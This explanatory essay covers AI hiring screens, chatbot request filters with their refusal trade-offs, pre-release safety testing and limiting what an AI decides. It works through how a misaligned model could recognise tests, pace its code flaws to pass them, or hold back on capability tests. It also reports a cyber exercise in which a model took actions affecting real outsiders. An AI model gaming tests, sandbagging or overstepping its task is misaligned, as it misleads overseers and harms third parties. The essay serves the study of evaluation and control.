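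The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires an assessment before it goes on sale. Developers must state how accurate the software is and design it so that people can oversee it. The accuracy requirement comes closer to counting mistakes, but the Act doesn't prescribe a particular measure of accuracy, and a single accuracy figure weights both kinds of mistake equally. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

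### The case for AI screening

Human recruiters also make mistakes, and most employers have never measured them. Expert judgement can be very inconsistent. Arbuzov describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Roy and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and colleagues (2018) on managers who could overrule a hiring test. Managers who overruled it more often tended to hire people who left the job sooner, which suggests that their instincts were often worse than the test.

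Software can also read every application. Suppose a recruiter has time to read only 300 of the 1,000 applications, picked at random, but judges those perfectly. She hires 120 suitable people and nobody unsuitable, but rejects another 280 suitable people because she hasn't read their applications. The employer's total is 120 and the customers' is 240. The ordinary software at the strict setting makes 48 bad hires, but the totals are higher, at 144 for the employer and 432 for the customers.

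Pagan and colleagues stress that their findings don't show AI screening to be worse overall than human screening. None of these experiments followed applicants after they were hired, so they can't show which kind of screening is better. A company could learn more by having recruiters and a model judge the same applications separately, then hiring some of the people they disagree about.

The best argument for screening applicants with a language model may be that its faults are easier to find and fix than a recruiter's. An auditor can test a model on thousands of matched résumés in an afternoon, change the pass mark or the prompt, and test it again. Few recruiters would agree to that much testing. A biased model can harm more applicants than a biased recruiter because many companies may use it, but a developer who corrects the model can also help applicants at all of those companies at once.

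## Filters on AI requests and safety tests of AI models

Language models are also screened themselves. A developer tests a new model to decide whether to release it. After release, a filter determines which requests the model answers. Harmful requests are rare, but a dangerous answer or a dangerous model can do far more damage than a bad hire, so the weights on the four outcomes are much more unequal than in the hiring example.

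### The outcomes of a request filter

A request is suitable if answering it does no harm. Admitting a request means answering it, and rejecting it means refusing. So a harmful request is wrongly admitted if it is answered, and a harmless one is wrongly rejected if it is refused.

| | Developer | User | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request answered | Keeps a customer | Gets help | Sometimes benefit from the user's work |
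| Harmful request answered | Risks lawsuits and bad publicity | Gets help with a harmful plan | May suffer serious harm |
| Harmless request refused | May lose a customer | Loses time or goes without help | Lose any benefit from the user's work |
| Harmful request refused | Avoids the risk | Has to look elsewhere | Are safer |

Users are like applicants who gain from any job, because everyone who sends a request wants an answer. If only users' payoffs counted, there would be no filter. The case for a filter depends on outsiders, who never use the chatbot and don't know when a filter has protected them.

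Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 994,900 | 5 |
| Refused | 5,000 | 95 |

Only 1.9% of the refused requests are harmful. The filter also lowers accuracy. The chatbot makes 5,005 errors with the filter and would make 100 if it answered every request, so anyone who judged the filter by accuracy would switch it off.

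The filter prevents 95 harmful answers but causes 5,000 wrongful refusals, so it is worth having only if one harmful answer is worse than about 53 wrongful refusals (5,000/95 ≈ 52.6). This ratio rises as harmful requests become rarer. With 10 harmful requests in the million instead of 100, it would be about 526.

Whether 53 wrongful refusals are too many for each harmful answer blocked depends on the subject. If a wrongful refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the filter is worthwhile only if a harmful answer would do more than $53 of damage on average. Help with a rude prank probably does less damage than that, but help with a biological weapon could easily do more, even if it almost never leads to an attack. If one such answer in ten million led to an attack that did $1 billion of damage, the average damage would be $100 per answer. It therefore makes sense to filter a few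 subjects strictly and not filter the rest.

A filter that passes this test may still be too strict. Suppose a stricter setting stops 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. It prevents four more harmful answers but refuses about 15,000 more harmless requests, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 3,750 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. Comparing the stricter setting with no filter would give a ratio of only 202 and hide how little the change achieves.

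The average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests are about infectious diseases, and all 5,000 wrongful refusals come from these. People who ask about infectious diseases, such as nurses and virologists, are then refused half the time, while people who ask about anything else are never refused, even though the average rate is only 0.5%.

### What developers report, and who sets the balance

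The example's error rates are similar to some real ones. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published results for its Constitutional Classifiers, a filter aimed mainly at questions about weapons of mass destruction. With the filter, the model refused over 95% of a large set of artificial attempts to get forbidden answers, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In the example, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% would give a break-even ratio of 40, and a rate of 0.05% would give about 5 if the filter still stopped 95% of harmful requests.

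The refusal figures are more reliable than the 95%. A developer can read a random sample of refused requests and count the harmless ones, which an employer can't do with rejected applicants. But the developer rarely learns what someone did with an answer, so it doesn't know how many harmful requests got through. Artificial attempts substitute for this missing information, but real ones may be easier or harder to catch.

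A filter also has to be running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. If the filter in the example failed to screen even a tenth of all traffic, the number of harmful requests answered would rise from 5 to 14.5, though the filter's measured error rates would stay the same.

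Anthropic chose the balance between the two mistakes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to a critic by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the safety measures that have cost the company commercially. He justifies them by citing worrying results from trials of how much the models help people with biology, and possible attempts at misuse that the company blocked. Giving up sales suggests that Anthropic puts some weight on harm to outsiders. But the safeguards also burden biologists whose questions get refused, and those biologists didn't choose how strict to make them.

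A developer that considered only its own losses could reject a filter worth having or adopt one that isn't. Suppose a harmful answer does as much harm as 200 wrongful refusals, so the filter in the example is worth having. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm from harmful answers, through lawsuits, and half the harm from wrongful refusals, through lost customers, then a harmful answer is 200 × 0.1/0.5 = 40 times as bad for the developer as a wrongful refusal. That is below 53, so it would not use the filter. A developer that fears one bad news story more than thousands of annoyed customers would make the opposite mistake and use a filter that isn't worth having.

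### Testing a model before release

When a developer tests a new model, the model is the subject, and admitting it means releasing it. A model is suitable here if it would not cause serious harm when used.

| | Developer | Public | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model released | Earns revenue | Gets a useful tool | Same as the developer's |
| Unsafe model released | Earns revenue until something goes wrong | May suffer severe harm | Gains if it can act on aims of its own |
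| Safe model held back | Loses revenue | Goes without the tool | Same as the developer's |
| Unsafe model held back | Loses revenue but avoids a disaster | Stays safe from its public use | Gains nothing |

If an unsafe model is just unreliable, ordinary testing works well. The last column matters if the model is misaligned, meaning that it behaves as if it had aims that conflict with the developer's. This doesn't require consciousness or real desires. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this behaviour to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

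Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but selection can produce the same result by accident. In an experiment that Kovařík and colleagues cite, researchers checked how quickly digital organisms copied themselves during particular periods, to try to weed out the fast ones. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly at all other times.

### What a thousand clean tests prove

Kovařík and colleagues study this problem with a game in which a company has an AI model that writes computer code. The company initially thinks the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the model only if it finds no deliberate security flaw. Customers then use the released model 10,000 times. An aligned model always writes secure code, so it always passes the tests.

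How much a clean record proves depends on how a misaligned model would behave:

| Behaviour of a misaligned model | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 uses if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a flaw to 1% of tasks, in tests and in use | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from use, and picks the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |
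| Can always tell tests from use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

If a misaligned model has a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on each task, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record lowers the odds that the model is misaligned from even to about 1 to 23,000, so it is very strong evidence against such misalignment. It is weaker evidence against rarer misbehaviour. A model that adds a flaw to one task in 1,000 passes 37% of the time, and its customers can expect ten flaws in 10,000 tasks.

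If the model can always tell tests from use, it writes secure code in every test and flawed code in every use. Aligned and misaligned models produce the same test results, so the company learns nothing about alignment, however many tests it runs. The incentive formula for job applicants implies that such tests give the model no reason to behave well in use, because its behaviour there doesn't affect its chance of release.

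The middle row needs a short calculation. Suppose the model gains 1 from each flaw in use and nothing from secure code. If it adds flaws at a rate p, its expected gain is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws afterwards. This is highest at p = 1/1,001. Doubling the number of tests would lower the best rate to 1/2,001. The model would still pass 37% of the time but would add only about five flaws. More tests therefore limit the damage without making it any likelier that the company catches the model. If the model also gained from ordinary secure work, by even a thousandth of what it gains from a flaw, it would do best never to add one.

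Multiplying the last two columns gives the expected number of flaws after a clean record, which is about 0.004 in the first row, 2.7 in the second and 5,000 in the third. The company sees the same 1,000 clean tests in all three cases, but the expected harm differs by a factor of over a million.

Real models may fall between the second and third rows, because some situations contain signs of whether they are tests and others don't. Kovařík and colleagues show that where these signs appear affects whether extra tests help. If they appear in 1% of uses and never in tests, a misaligned model does best to write secure code unless it sees one. It then passes every test, however many there are, and adds about 100 flaws in use. If the signs appear mainly in tests, the absence of a sign suggests real use, so the model may misbehave in a test that lacks one, and extra tests can catch it.

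These calculations also assume that the company recognises every flaw it finds. If a misaligned model can do harm that looks like good work or an honest mistake, a clean record doesn't show whether it has done such harm. Kovařík and colleagues present the game as a way to find weak assumptions in a safety argument, and they warn against treating its numbers as predictions.

### How well a developer can rule out a dangerous release

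Recent evidence doesn't settle how closely current models resemble the third row. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The exercise took place on a simulated network, but the model also had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Testing can therefore harm third parties before anyone decides whether to release a model, and the table of four outcomes doesn't include this harm.

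A failure like this is informative even if models can recognise tests, because a model hiding its behaviour would have passed. Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. Of the two, only better training should make the models safer in use.

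Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on more than clean test results. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

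METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe as of July was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

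A risk that is low because a model's capabilities are limited may not stay low. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, a 10% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15%. If the next model is much more capable and the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned and unstopped rises to 90%, the overall risk is 1.35%, nine times as high, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned. More capable models may also get past safeguards more easily, which would raise the risk further.

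It is also hard to rule out a capability by testing, although a successful test does prove that the model has it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a strategic model may fail a test of something it can do. The argument from limited capabilities therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't holding back.

METR has also questioned Anthropic's ratings of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about these risks. In November, after getting much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So reviewers can accept a decision to release a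 model while doubting the evidence for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditing such claims is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

### Limiting what an AI can decide

A developer or customer who can't tell whether a model is aligned can still choose how much to let it decide. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), a working paper by economists at MIT and Northwestern University, studies this choice with a medical example. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. An AI picks which patients to treat, and it may be aligned or may do as much harm as it can.

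The designer can limit the AI by fixing how many patients it treats or by restricting the information it gets about them. The designer then weighs the best possible result against the worst.

Suppose the treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. Without the AI, the designer can't tell them apart and does best to treat nobody. Two ways of using the AI give these totals:

| | Best case | Worst case | Total with a weight of 5/8 on the worst case |
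|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full information, treat 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Restricted information, treat 150 | +150 | −50 | **+25** |

With full information, an aligned AI finds exactly the 400 patients whom the treatment helps, and a misaligned one finds 400 whom the treatment harms. Each extra point in the best case lowers the worst case by a point. Fudenberg and Liang prove that if the AI's information is unrestricted, changing the number of patients it treats can't improve this trade-off. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore ignore the AI.

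Restricting the information can improve the trade-off between risk and gain. In the last row, the AI can learn from the data that a patient will certainly benefit, but not that anyone's chance of benefiting is below one third. In the best case, it treats 150 patients who will certainly benefit. In the worst case, it treats 150 patients who each have a one-third chance, so the treatment helps 50 and harms 100. The designer now risks losing 50 points to gain 150.

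The designer deliberately restricts evidence about one kind of outcome more than the other. If a treatment usually harms people, the AI needs evidence about who will benefit, but the designer should restrict evidence about who will suffer most, because it is mainly useful to a misaligned AI. If the treatment usually helps, the designer should instead restrict evidence about who will certainly benefit.

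Fudenberg and Liang also ask which groups of patients to leave to the AI. For their three age groups, the model implies these limits:

| Age | Share of patients whom treatment helps | Use the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |

A designer who becomes more cautious should stop using the AI for the oldest patients first. Treating none of them is already right for 90%, so the AI can improve decisions only a little. It can improve them most where the share of patients whom treatment would help is close to the treatment threshold, here 50%, because treating everyone or nobody makes the most mistakes there. If the gain from helping a patient (G) and the loss from harming one (L) aren't equal, the threshold is L/(G + L), as in cost-sensitive learning.

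The model is a good argument against giving an AI all the available data just because more data usually improves predictions. But it would be hard to apply to a language model that reads medical notes, because the designer has to know how much the notes could reveal. It also allows only two kinds of AI, one that does everything right and one that does as much harm as possible, and most real failures are probably somewhere in between.

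In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) find that it is rational to trust an AI with every possible decision only if its values are almost perfectly aligned, but that trusting it with one kind of decision can be rational even if they aren't. People already trust financial advisers in this way, because the advisers' knowledge is worth more to them than the fees they would rather not pay. A release test that checks only whether a model is safe in general is therefore stricter than many uses require.

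### The price of strict gates

The argument for strictness is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and would mostly hurt people who had no say in the decision. A pandemic is one example, since nobody can compensate its victims. In such cases, a developer should accept many wrongful refusals, and should hold back a model if it can establish only that the model is probably safe.

Strict filters and tests can also harm people, but these harms attract less attention than a dangerous answer does. A nurse may give up on a question about drug doses, or a patient may be treated a year later because a safe model wasn't released. Suppose a new model would bring the public one unit of benefit a month, and another month of tests would lower the chance of a disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. The delay is worthwhile if the harm from the disaster would outweigh 1,000 months of benefit, as it might well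 do for the worst disasters. If the model can recognise the tests, however, the public may lose a month of benefit without any reduction in risk.

Withholding a model from release also protects people less than it seems to, because the developer may still use it internally. Anthropic considers internal use the more likely route to a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment its report covers. A strict release test does little to reduce that risk unless the company also restricts what the model can do in internal use.

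A developer can reduce the harm from request filters in ways that have fewer drawbacks than loosening every threshold. It can send doubtful requests to a second, slower check, or give verified researchers wider access. It can also publish how often it refuses harmless requests in each subject. Biologists could then see whether they receive half of all the refusals, and dispute the threshold with the developer.
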